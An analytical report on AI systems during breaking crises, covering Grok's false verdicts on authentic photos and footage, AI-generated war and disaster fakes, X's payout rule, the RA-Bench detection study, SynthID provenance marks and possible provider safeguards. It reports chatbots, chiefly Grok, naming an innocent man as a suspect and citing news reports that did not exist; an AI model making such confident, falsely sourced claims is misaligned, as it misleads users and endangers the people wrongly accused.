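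Conspiracy theorists called a survivor with blood on his face a "crisis actor", meaning someone who pretends to be a victim. The photograph of him was authentic, but Grok labeled it "staged" or "fake", and users shared its reply as proof. Others circulated a picture, made with Google's Nano Banana Pro image model, of someone painting fake blood onto the man's face. Stockwell reports that a deepfake of a survivor staging his injuries drew more than 10 million views and that Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, also shared it.

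When AFP and Information Age asked xAI for comment, both received what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The company gave neither an explanation, so outsiders can only infer what went wrong from Grok's answers.

### A wrong name after the Kirk shooting

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. While the killer was still at large, a rumor on X named a man from Utah as the suspect. Asked whether it was true, Grok replied that the man was the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported it. The man, a 77-year-old retired banker, told *The New York Times* the next day that he had been in Toronto at the time.

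This answer cited reports that did not exist, which made it worse than the answers about the Tel Aviv video, where the cited outlets had published real reports about something else. Anyone who trusted the named outlets had no reason to doubt the accusation. A picture of the man accompanied the accusation, and Grok added that it appeared to show him at the scene.

*After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, describes further mistakes. A day after doctors pronounced Kirk dead, Perplexity's account on X wrote that he was still alive. Grok called the video of the shooting satire and wrote that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". A Google AI summary stated that a Ukrainian website had put Kirk on a list of the country's enemies, and pro-Kremlin accounts cited this as evidence. Google replied that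 most such queries returned accurate answers, that this summary broke its policies and that the company was taking action. X and Perplexity did not reply to NewsGuard.

### How chatbots have done in wider tests

Grok's striking failures are not a reliable measure of its overall accuracy, and it does better on a broader sample. *Fact-check?* cites a comparison in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, an older version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a slightly lower figure for Grok, about 54%. Grok therefore agreed with the professionals almost as often as they agreed with each other, but they differed so often that this is a low bar. The comparison is also weak evidence of how Grok performs on the first evening of an attack, when a fact-checker can phone a hospital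 and a chatbot can't.

The most recent broad test is more favorable. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). AI summaries on search pages did worse than both. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, did not respond to NPR.

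But NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 stories, so other reporting on them had probably appeared too. Full Fact's trial, which found 39 major errors, was closer to crisis conditions because the charity asked its questions before publishing its own articles. The answers that improved afterward often cited those articles, but others stayed wrong. An error count can't be compared directly with NPR's success rate, but the trial's results suggest that chatbots do worse before fact-checks exist. X did not reply to the charity.

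NewsGuard's monthly audits from 2025 support this. Its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that chatbots made fewer errors in July because there was less breaking news. In June, during the Israel-Iran war, events had outpaced the fact-checks available to chatbots.

### Waiting for independent sources

A provider could stop its chatbot from stating a claim as fact until several independent sources support it. This rule would have excluded Edward Crabtree, who appeared on only one website. Registration dates are usually public, so software could also disregard any site registered after the event. Text that a user pastes into the conversation should not count as a source.

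The sources must have independent owners, because propagandists can produce pages in bulk. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. Euronews (2025) reported that in one test, six chatbots repeated an insult falsely attributed to the speaker of Moldova's parliament, and several linked to Pravda sites. The story imitated a Romanian news outlet and used AI-generated audio of his voice. Blocking the sites helps only for a while. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda's websites and then cited the network's social media posts instead.

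Two of Grok's errors would have passed a simple count of sources. CBS, Newsweek and CNN are independent of one another, but independence is not enough. The sources must also support the exact claim, including where and when a video was filmed. In the Kirk case, Grok listed three outlets that had not reported its claim. Telling the model to find three sources is therefore too weak a safeguard. Separate software would have to open each cited page and check that the claim is there.

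*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, gives direct evidence that better sources help. Researchers gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles along with each claim they had to judge. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But PolitiFact had already checked those claims, and in the first hours of a crisis a collection of fact-checks would have nothing on new ones. It could still help with old footage and recycled hoaxes. For new claims, the chatbot would have to answer that nobody has confirmed them, as Grok did with the Qaani rumor. The rule of waiting for confirmation would need an exception for reports of physical danger, like those of the Chilean tsunami.

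### Declining to name suspects

A rule against naming a suspect before the police do would have protected the retired banker. Once the police name someone, the chatbot can attribute the name to them, and the attribution remains accurate even if they accuse the wrong person.

The Bondi case is a reason to extend the rule to victims. A chatbot that can't establish whether a photograph is genuine should not call the person in it a fraud. Misidentifying the hero is less serious, because it deprives someone of credit but is unlikely to make anyone the target of a mob.

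Evidence on refusals is mixed. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots, when tested on false claims in the news, repeated them 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that most of them declined many questions about news and politics in 2024, while in 2025 they answered every prompt. Refusing probably prevented some errors, but the companies also added web search between the two tests, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Claude's rate stayed at 10% while Perplexity's rose from zero to 47%, so answering more questions doesn't always lead to more errors.

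### Giving the same answer to the same question

Two people who ask about the same video at the same minute should not get opposite answers. Grok's replies about the airport did not meet this standard, and Google Lens has a similar problem. In *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, Full Fact found that Lens's summaries changed each time the same search was repeated. Google attributed the errors Full Fact reported to the visual search results rather than the summaries, so part of the inconsistency may also come from the search results.

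For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact tested the consistency of leading models by asking them the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the models were inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. The questions covered topics such as voter ID and asylum support, where the facts change slowly, so answers should vary more in a crisis.

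A provider could have the model draft several answers and compare them. At a 31% chance of confirming the airport video, five independent drafts would disagree about 84% of the time. If they disagreed, the provider could send a fixed reply that the footage is unconfirmed. This would multiply the computation needed, but only for questions about unfolding events. The check would miss errors that the model makes every time.

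When hundreds of people ask about the same video, the provider could have one person check it and then reuse that answer. The 353 requests under a single post clearly showed X where to send a fact-checker. If a shared answer is wrong, everyone who asked gets the same mistake, so the provider would have to correct it quickly and attach the correction to earlier replies. Doing this is easier for Grok than for most chatbots, because its replies on X are public and the company controls the site.

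### Showing a live warning

Live warnings have the weakest supporting evidence. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a made-up story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a French magazine that had never published it. Meta AI added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as successful debunks. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who studies digital persuasion, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse an answer that mostly repeats the falsehood.

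The survivor's accusers shared Grok's reply on its own, and anyone sharing a screenshot can crop out a warning banner beside the answer. A provider could instead put the warning in the answer's first sentence and word it for the question, for example, "Nobody has confirmed where this video was filmed."

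## AI-made footage of the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 Iran war produced far more AI-made footage than the twelve-day war of June 2025, the source of the fake airport video that confused Grok. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, several Gulf states and American bases. By 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-made videos and images, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. *The New York Times* counted more than 110 different fakes in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. BBC Verify found examples with hundreds of millions of views in total.

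Many of the fakes showed Iranian successes that never happened. A clip of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times. Another, of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, drew tens of millions of views while people in the city feared real strikes. On 1 March a video on X supposedly showed the wreck of the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, Tuquero (2026) compared the video with photographs of the carrier for PolitiFact and found that the lines on the deck did not match.

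Pictures of American soldiers in Iranian captivity were circulating by 12 March, some with the logo of Google's Gemini in the corner. On 29 March a 16-second video of captured Israeli soldiers appeared on X and collected more than 15,000 likes in three days, according to *False* (2026), a fact-check by Annie Lab, a University of Hong Kong project. Another post claimed the same clip showed 43 Americans captured by Iran, although the men wore Israeli flag patches.

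Some fakes imitated the sources that people use to check claims. Iranian strikes hit the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain on the first day of the war. The next day, a fake satellite photograph that exaggerated the damage began to spread, and the state-linked newspaper *The Tehran Times* shared it. BBC Verify noticed that three parked vehicles were in the same spots as in a genuine satellite image from February 2025. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, so independent analysts had fewer recent images to compare such pictures with. The Decoder reports that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* took down several pictures of Iran because they were probably AI-made. The pictures had come through photo agencies, so a chatbot that relied only on established outlets could have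 encountered them too.

AI-made footage was a minority of the misleading material. People also passed off footage of a 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, old missile strikes and video games as scenes from the war. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, searched the public data on X's Community Notes and found more than 5,000 notes written since the war began that mentioned AI. About 8% of all notes from the previous two months did, compared with 1.5% at the time of the 2024 US election. Note writers can be wrong about which posts used AI, and the search terms included "bot", so some notes may have been about automated accounts. But the rise is large. Even a perfect safeguard on generators would not have prevented most of the disputed posts.

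The fakes also gave people a reason to dismiss real pictures. After an attack killed at least 168 people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, X users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the scene. The photograph was real, but Grok kept identifying it as old for hours. Grok also labeled genuine videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fed rumors about his whereabouts. Jeremy Carrasco, an expert on AI content, believes this doubt about authentic footage does more harm than the fakes (Mother Jones, 2026).

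### X's rule for paid accounts

On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would suspend users from Creator Revenue Sharing, the program through which it pays popular accounts, for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI. A second violation would make the suspension permanent. X would find violations through Community Notes, or through metadata and other signals that AI tools leave in a file. 404 Media (2026), which published the announcement, pointed out that suspended accounts could still share the footage. Twitter's 2022 policy, since abandoned, had at least covered misleading posts with a warning.

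The rule was still a change of direction for X, which had dropped most of its misinformation policies under Elon Musk and called them censorship, according to AFP's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* in Digital Journal. It followed from Bier's claim that 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were after the payments. X publishes no figures to check this against, but one of his examples lends it some support. X found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. He had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the first strikes.

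Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. To qualify for payment, an account needs a paid subscription and five million views in three months. Graham called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for accounts that qualify. At his estimated rate, though, ten million views by verified users would earn only $80 to $120. That is little for one successful video but worth having for someone who runs dozens of accounts and can make a new clip in minutes, so the penalty probably affects operators like the man in Pakistan most.

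X's rule applies only to users who earn money from the site. In *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, published in The Times of Israel, Tress listed the gaps: most X users earn nothing from the site, Bier did not mention AI-made photographs, and he did not say whether X would show the fakes to fewer people. The rule also did not cover video-game footage or real images with false captions. The satellite picture in *The Tehran Times* was a still image, and its publisher was presumably not seeking advertising money. The same is true of the AI-made picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that the Iranian embassy in Austria posted after the Minab attack.

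It did not cover other platforms either. Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online manipulation, traced a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign that drew more than 145 million views in under two weeks. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026) attributes 72% of those views to TikTok. TikTok and Meta did not answer when BBC Verify asked whether they would take similar action.

In mid-March, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI-made war content. A fake clip of an Iranian strike on Israel, posted by a paying account that was eligible for revenue, got more views than Bier's announcement. Another paying account ignored Bier's request to label an AI-made video of the Burj Khalifa on fire, which stayed online and passed two million views. X did not respond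 when AFP asked how many accounts it had cut off from payments, according to Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026).

The rule's weakness is how X learns about violations. Metadata is often missing, and a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of Community Notes are never published. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech thought the rule reasonable in principle but doubted that X could achieve both high precision (the share of flagged videos that really are AI-made) and high recall (the share of AI-made videos that get flagged). A rule that waits for a published note will have low recall. X could raise recall by running detection software on every war video, but it would then also punish people who had filmed real strikes. How many would depend on the quality of the software.

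Bier gave no end date, and his wording covers any armed conflict, so the rule X made in response to this war will also apply from the start of the next one. It would not apply to an earthquake or to the invented van attack.

### What the makers of video generators did

None of the companies that make video generators appears to have announced a safeguard for the war. On 24 March, during the war, OpenAI said it would close its video app, Sora, and the service that let developers use the model. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who referred to the company's focus and growing demand for computing power. Coda Story observed that Iran threw itself into synthetic propaganda the same day, which the magazine considered a coincidence. An article in The Verge, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes critics of Sora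 who complained that such companies change course for business reasons and not because of harm.

On 10 June OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report on two groups of accounts, probably from China, that it had banned for misusing its models. Companies also ban accounts without announcing it, so some may have acted privately against makers of war footage.

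The only visible protection was the providers' standing rules. Sora, for example, was not supposed to depict violence, and every video was meant to carry a visible watermark. Before the war, NewsGuard asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims, and it refused four. NewsGuard could find no clear reason why Sora made some and refused others (*OpenAI’s Sora*).

Google's position is easier to judge because its tools leave a mark that outsiders can look for. Fact-checkers found the mark in the Bahrain satellite picture, the embassy's schoolbag and the video of captured Israeli soldiers. That video appeared a month into the war, long after newspapers had described the fakes in detail, so Google had plenty of time to notice what people were making. Tighter filters on photorealistic scenes of the war might have stopped some of these fakes, though a risky request is hard to recognize when the prompt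 describes men in uniform sitting on a beach.

These cases don't show that Google's tools made more of the fakes than other companies' tools did. Fakes with a readable mark are the easiest to trace, so they are bound to be overrepresented among fakes of known origin.

Google acted quickly when its own product was the obvious source of misleading images. In July 2026 it launched an experimental image generator inside Google Earth, and misleading reconstructions made with it soon spread. The company withdrew the tool within a day, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026). A fake satellite photograph had circulated four months earlier, on the second day of the Iran war.

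### Can anyone catch a fake after its release?

If providers generate such footage on request, platforms, fact-checkers and viewers have to recognize it later. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests how well software and people do this. Liang, Ma and colleagues released its dataset, RA-Bench, in August 2026, with 1,830 real clips, about ten seconds long on average, and 16,056 generated ones. The real clips show wars, disasters, accidents, public-health emergencies and other major events. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame and a written description of each real clip, and each generator produced its own version of what followed. Four of the generators were open-source, and the other five were closed-source models that companies run and sell access to.

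The five closed-source services rejected some requests on safety grounds but still produced 8,736 of a possible 9,150 clips, or about 95%. Filters designed for ordinary days therefore let through nearly everything in a collection of crisis scenes. This does not prove that the filters were lax, because many of the clips showed harmless things such as rocket launches.

Detection software usually gives each video a score for how likely it is to be AI-made. Researchers summarize its performance as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen fake video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to give real videos higher scores than fakes.

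Liang and colleagues tested seven traditional detectors, which look for statistical traces that generators leave in frames or motion. These detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench, their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. The best result for any one detector on any one generator was 72.1%, and 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairings had an AUC below 50%.

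When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of real videos, the seven detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes on RA-Bench, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of videos at random would have worked about as well. A platform also couldn't have picked the right detector from the published scores, because detectors' rankings on earlier tests did little to predict their rankings on RA-Bench. The earlier tests used different videos and generators, so the fall in AUC doesn't measure the effect of crisis footage alone.

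General-purpose AI models did somewhat better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten that the researchers tried, scored 63.4% on the average of its accuracy on real clips and its accuracy on fakes, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained specifically to detect AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes in a smaller set built from 150 real clips. When the researchers put the same clips through a simulation of what happens to video as people share it online, these detectors caught only 1.4% of the fakes because they classed almost everything as real. Platforms mostly receive copies of copies, so the lower figure is closer to their situation.

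Human reviewers did better than the traditional detectors, but not well enough to be relied on. Twenty reviewers watched the clips in random order without knowing where they came from, and labeled each one real, generated or uncertain. They recognized 68.6% of the open-source clips as generated, but only 52.9% of the closed-source ones. They recognized 40.7% of the clips from Seedance 2.0 and 45.1% of those from Kling, both Chinese services. In a follow-up, 633 of the generated clips looked real to all five reviewers who saw them.

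The reviewers also mistook 22.8% of real clips for AI-generated ones, and that error may matter more in a war. If closed-source AI services made 100 of 1,000 videos from a conflict and the rest were real, viewers with the same error rates would correctly reject about 53 of the fakes and wrongly reject about 205 of the real videos. About four in five of the videos they rejected would be genuine. Most clips in the test were fake, which may have made the reviewers more suspicious than people usually are, but people following a war may be just as suspicious after weeks of headlines about fakes.

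RA-Bench reviewers had a harder task than fact-checkers in one respect. They watched clips without sound, captions or account names, and had no time to look anything up. Fact-checkers search for earlier copies of an image, compare street signs with maps and ask why a sinking aircraft carrier was filmed only once. These methods exposed many of the war's fakes, but they take hours, and even crude fakes can spread in the meantime. The Belgian broadcaster VRT judged that an older model had made a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, and said the smoke looked like something out of a cartoon. RA-Bench also left out Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, so it cannot show how recognizable their output is.

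In this test, closed-source clips fooled people more often than open-source ones. This matters to providers because companies that run their own models can refuse a request or mark the result.

### Provenance marks and the fake photographs of Maduro

A provenance mark helps a fact-checker establish where a file came from without guessing. Two kinds are in common use. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to a file that states which tool made it and how it was later edited. SynthID, which Google developed, puts an invisible watermark into the image, sound or video, and Google's software can detect it. The signed record contains more information than the watermark, but it can get lost when someone uploads or converts the file. The watermark is more durable, so OpenAI decided to use both.

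SynthID had its clearest success in a crisis on 3 January 2026. Soon after Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro, a picture spread of him between two agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The White House had released no photograph, so nobody could compare the picture with a real one. EBU Spotlight found a SynthID watermark in a clean copy, although only in small areas, and thought that later alterations had weakened the signal. It then checked every photograph in an Instagram slideshow of Maduro on the airfield and found strong watermarks in all of them. Trump later posted a real photograph, in which Maduro wore a grey tracksuit.

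A watermark check requires no facts about the event, so it can work before police statements, witnesses and official photographs arrive. The man who made the first image admitted it two days later, writing on X, "This photo I created with AI went viral worldwide" (Tuquero, 2026, *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*). By then an American activist's Facebook post of the picture had 14,000 shares. The check did not stop the picture from spreading, since it helps only people who think to run it and see the result.

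A mark proves that a participating company's tool made or edited the file, not that the event is false. Maduro, for example, really was in American custody. During the Iran war, Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The audio was AI-made, but the message was his own. A photographer who uses an AI tool to retouch a genuine picture of a bombed street may also leave a mark on it, which anyone who wants to deny the bombing can then cite.

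A correct AI label also does not make a video's claims true. Wu and colleagues describe a video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, China, that was labeled as AI-generated. The authorities still detained the person who published it, because no bridge had collapsed. OpenAI similarly warns that its checking tool can confirm that an image came from OpenAI, but not that the image is accurate or appears in the right context.

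A missing mark proves even less. The file may have come from a camera, from a generator that adds no mark, or from a marked original that lost its mark, so OpenAI's tool gives no result either way when it finds no mark. Fact-checkers then have to rely on visible mistakes, which better generators will make less often. One AI-made video of Venezuelans celebrating Maduro's fall drew 5.3 million views, and Tuquero exposed it partly by counting the stars on the flags.

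Coverage is growing but uneven. Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI began adding it to images on 19 May, eleven weeks after the first strikes on Iran, and to audio on 31 July (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*). Images its tools made before 19 May have at most the signed record. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs but does not list video.

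Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now offers everyone a detector and lists OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao and, soon, Apple as partners. The list does not include xAI, whose Grok makes images, or the companies behind Seedance and Kling, the two services that fooled RA-Bench's reviewers most often. These companies may mark their output in other ways, and Chinese rules require services there to label AI-made content, but Google's detector would not necessarily find those marks. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* points out that many open-source models add no marks. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) objects that many makers of such tools have little reason to start adding them. In the EU, they now have a legal reason, since transparency duties for AI-made content took effect on 2 August 2026.

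Chatbots could make more use of existing marks. BBC Verify saw many cases in which Grok told users that the fake Tel Aviv video was real. Developers have been able to connect OpenAI's checker to their own software since July, and Gemini can already look for SynthID in uploaded pictures. Any provider could have its chatbot run the available checks before it comments on an image from a war. If the checks find a mark, the chatbot can say so hours before a fact-checker publishes anything. If they find none, it should say that it cannot tell whether the image is real.

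## Requests that an event makes dangerous: suspect photographs, riot images and storm warnings

A provenance mark helps only after a file exists. Request-time detection can spot a risky request earlier, before or while the model fulfils it, but the provider then has little to judge except the user's words and any uploaded picture. A request that is harmless in most weeks can be dangerous after an attack. For example, people ask image tools to sharpen blurry faces every day, and a wrong guess about a grandfather's features does no harm, but the same error in a photo of a suspect can put a stranger in danger.

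### The FBI's photographs of the Kirk suspect

On 11 September 2025, the day after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk, the FBI published grainy security-camera pictures of a "person of interest" and asked the public to help identify him. Several X users asked Grok to enhance them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok generated an image of a different man. It replaced the flag on the shirt in the original pictures with a white patch of random shapes and changed the outline of the sunglasses. When one user asked for better quality, the man in the new image looked like Nicolás Maduro.

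*AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, lists more errors in the image. The image added a watch, a meaningless symbol on the man's cap and a person in black trousers behind him. Only one of the six pictures the FBI released before the arrest showed his face from the front, and in it he wore a cap and sunglasses.

Such errors follow from how the tools work. Suppose a face fills 20 by 20 pixels in a camera still and the user wants it at 200 by 200. The tool has 400 pixels to work from and must produce 40,000, so it adds the rest based on what its training pictures make likely. Many different faces would shrink to the same 400 pixels, so even a perfect tool could return only one of them, and not necessarily the right one.

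The new picture nevertheless looked like better evidence than the real photograph. On 11 September the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted a version, with Grok's watermark still on it, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later added that the picture appeared to be an AI enhancement. The next day the authorities released a mugshot of the man they had arrested, Tyler Robinson. People compared it with the Grok picture, saw that the chin and nose differed, and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. Lead Stories, an American site, fact-checked a crisp video that an X user had presented as FBI footage. The video's maker admitted to using AI.

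After the Boston bombing, internet users wrongly matched the FBI's photographs to a missing student who looked similar. An AI-generated face creates a new way to misidentify people, because it may resemble someone with no connection to the photograph.

In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and within hours people on six social networks were using AI to "unmask" him. *Computer, Enhance* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Present Age, reports that the AI-generated face was then linked to the name Steve Grove, though the source of the name is unknown. By the next morning users were attacking two real people called Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and a gun-shop owner in Missouri. The newspaper later used court records to identify the agent, who was neither of them. After another shooting in the city that month, altered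 pictures showed the victim, Alex Pretti, holding a gun when he had been holding a phone.

Many of the people who made these pictures meant well. A researcher quoted in CP24's *AI-enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026) attributed much of the material to ordinary people who wanted to find out what had happened. The sheriff in Utah was also trying to help. A filter that looks for signs of malice would have allowed nearly all of these pictures.

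Within days of the Kirk shooting, DW's staff also used ChatGPT to make a sharpened image of the suspect, as a demonstration. xAI did not stop Grok from altering such images after the Kirk case. In February 2026 the FBI released doorbell footage of a masked figure at the home of Nancy Guthrie, a missing 84-year-old woman, and Grok removed the mask on request. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told NPR that when more than half of a face is hidden, AI cannot identify the person and hallucinates a face.

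### Songs, images and a news site after Southport

The murders at Southport in July 2024 made requests for songs and images hostile to minorities more dangerous, because crowds were attacking migrant communities that same week. Stockwell describes AI-generated songs that called on British people to "hunt down" groups associated with the perpetrator, and images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims.

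A standing rule against incitement ought to catch the song, at least if the lyrics are plain. The picture is harder to catch, because a request for men in flag shirts chasing other men down a street could come from a football fan or a cartoonist. A provider that knew only that something terrible had happened in Southport would have had no reason to connect the request to it. The provider would also have needed to know whom the rumors blamed, because that group was in danger. An entry for "Southport" that listed only the town, the date and the victims would have missed the hate directed at Muslims elsewhere in the country.

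The false name came from Channel3Now, the website that presented a rumor about the suspect as news. Stockwell reports that its owners set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. Regent (2026) reports in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that the Alan Turing Institute found the site earned its money through advertising networks, with minimal human oversight. AI probably wrote the article, but this evidence doesn't prove it, and neither account identifies a model.

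If AI did write it, the request was probably something like "turn these trending posts into a news story". Legitimate publishers send the same kind of request to a provider's API. Regent cites a count of 2,089 websites worldwide that look like news pages but consist of AI-generated text. A filter that checks requests one at a time can't distinguish these sites from a newspaper's drafting tool, and a block on rewriting news would affect both. But a provider could add a temporary instruction to its API during a crisis, so that no customer's software names a suspect whom the police have not named. It could also ask customers who publish automatically to identify themselves. The Turing Institute focused instead on how such sites make money, and recommended that Ofcom look at the problem in a consultation on advertising.

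### False storm alerts and disaster videos in 2026

In September 2026, Facebook users in several American states saw urgent warnings of severe storms that no forecaster had predicted. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes posts that each had a colorful AI-made radar map of one state, the names of its main cities, and a caption about flash floods, downed trees and power cuts. Apart from the state and cities, the posts were much the same. None gave a date, so a post could circulate for months and still seem urgent. The map of Indiana showed something like a hurricane, which would be very unusual so far inland.

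Many of the posts gave sensible advice, such as to charge devices and avoid flooded roads. Harm is more likely later, if people who have ignored three false warnings also ignore a real one, though Lead Stories did not measure this.

A series of fake disaster videos appeared in China in the same year. On 2 February a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed and killed five people. The next day a user posted a video of the collapse that Annie Lab judged to be AI-generated, probably from a photograph of the building work. A local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of the video in a news segment, then deleted its post.

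In June, a little plaster fell in a Shanghai metro station. A woman in another province read about it and used AI to make a video of a large part of the ceiling collapsing, according to 都市频道's *行拘！女子用AI生成并发布，涉上海地铁站虚假视频被处罚* (2026). During the July floods, videos claiming widespread power cuts set off panic buying of emergency supplies, Outlook India's *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response in China* reports, drawing on the BBC. After floodwater let hundreds of snakes out of a breeding farm in Guangxi, fakes showed crocodiles as well. In August, Shanghai police detained a 60-year-old man who had used AI to show a woman falling from a building in a typhoon (第一现场's *60岁男子用AI造谣台风天女子坠楼被拘* (2026)).

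Some fakes depict disasters that never happened. On 26 April, just before the May holiday, a video showed a glass-bottomed tourist bridge at Zhangjiajie snapping and visitors falling from it. Worried people telephoned the site to ask whether it was true, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), which republished a police account. A month later, another user posted an AI-written article falsely claiming that a cliff-side lift in the same area had broken down and trapped tourists for an hour.

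Most of these accounts come from Chinese police or state media, which choose the cases and describe the resulting "panic" in their own terms. Still, nearly all of them report that the makers wanted views and followers, a motive that also fits the American storm posts. Vargas (2026), in *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, found the same mixture of AI-made and recycled footage after disasters in Venezuela and China.

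### How a provider could spot such requests

Providers could keep a list of current events and compare each request with it. Staff, or an alert service such as GIFCT's, would add an entry with the place, the time, the people involved and the words that users are likely to use, in every relevant language. Software would look for requests close in meaning to the entry. A match could lead to a refusal or only to stricter rules, such as producing sketches instead of photographs. Uploaded pictures are easier to match, because software can compare them with fingerprints of known files. For the Kirk suspect, the list would have held six photographs.

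Wu and colleagues want providers to test whole editing sequences, because a user can ask for an empty street, then add water, then add a body, without any single step looking alarming. They also note that some image generators now search the web to get local details right. That makes a fake more convincing, since the street sign may be genuine, but a generator that looks up a town could also check whether the town is flooded.

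The list fails when the event is missing from it. Of the Chinese fakes described above, those of the Jiangsu bridge and the typhoon followed events that a provider would probably have listed. Another followed the fall of a few flakes of plaster, which no provider would have listed, and the Zhangjiajie fake followed no real event.

A second method needs no list. Software groups similar requests and raises an alarm when one group grows suddenly. If a provider normally gets 200 requests a day for flood scenes in a certain town, about eight an hour, then a hundred in one hour would stand out before anyone at the company had read the news. The same grouping would suit the storm alerts, where the sign of misuse is one request repeated with Indiana changed to Texas. But a sudden rise shows only that many people are interested, and all of them could be frightened residents.

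Reviewing accounts gives the best evidence of intent. Someone who asks for storm maps of twenty states, or rewords a refused request ten times, is probably not preparing a lesson. Review suits organized operations, like the Vietnamese content farm to which Lead Stories traced a fake video of Nancy Guthrie's kidnapping. But it is slow, and it would have found nothing objectionable in the sheriff's account. It also requires staff to read what users believed was private, which is overreach if a provider does it to everyone who mentions a flood.

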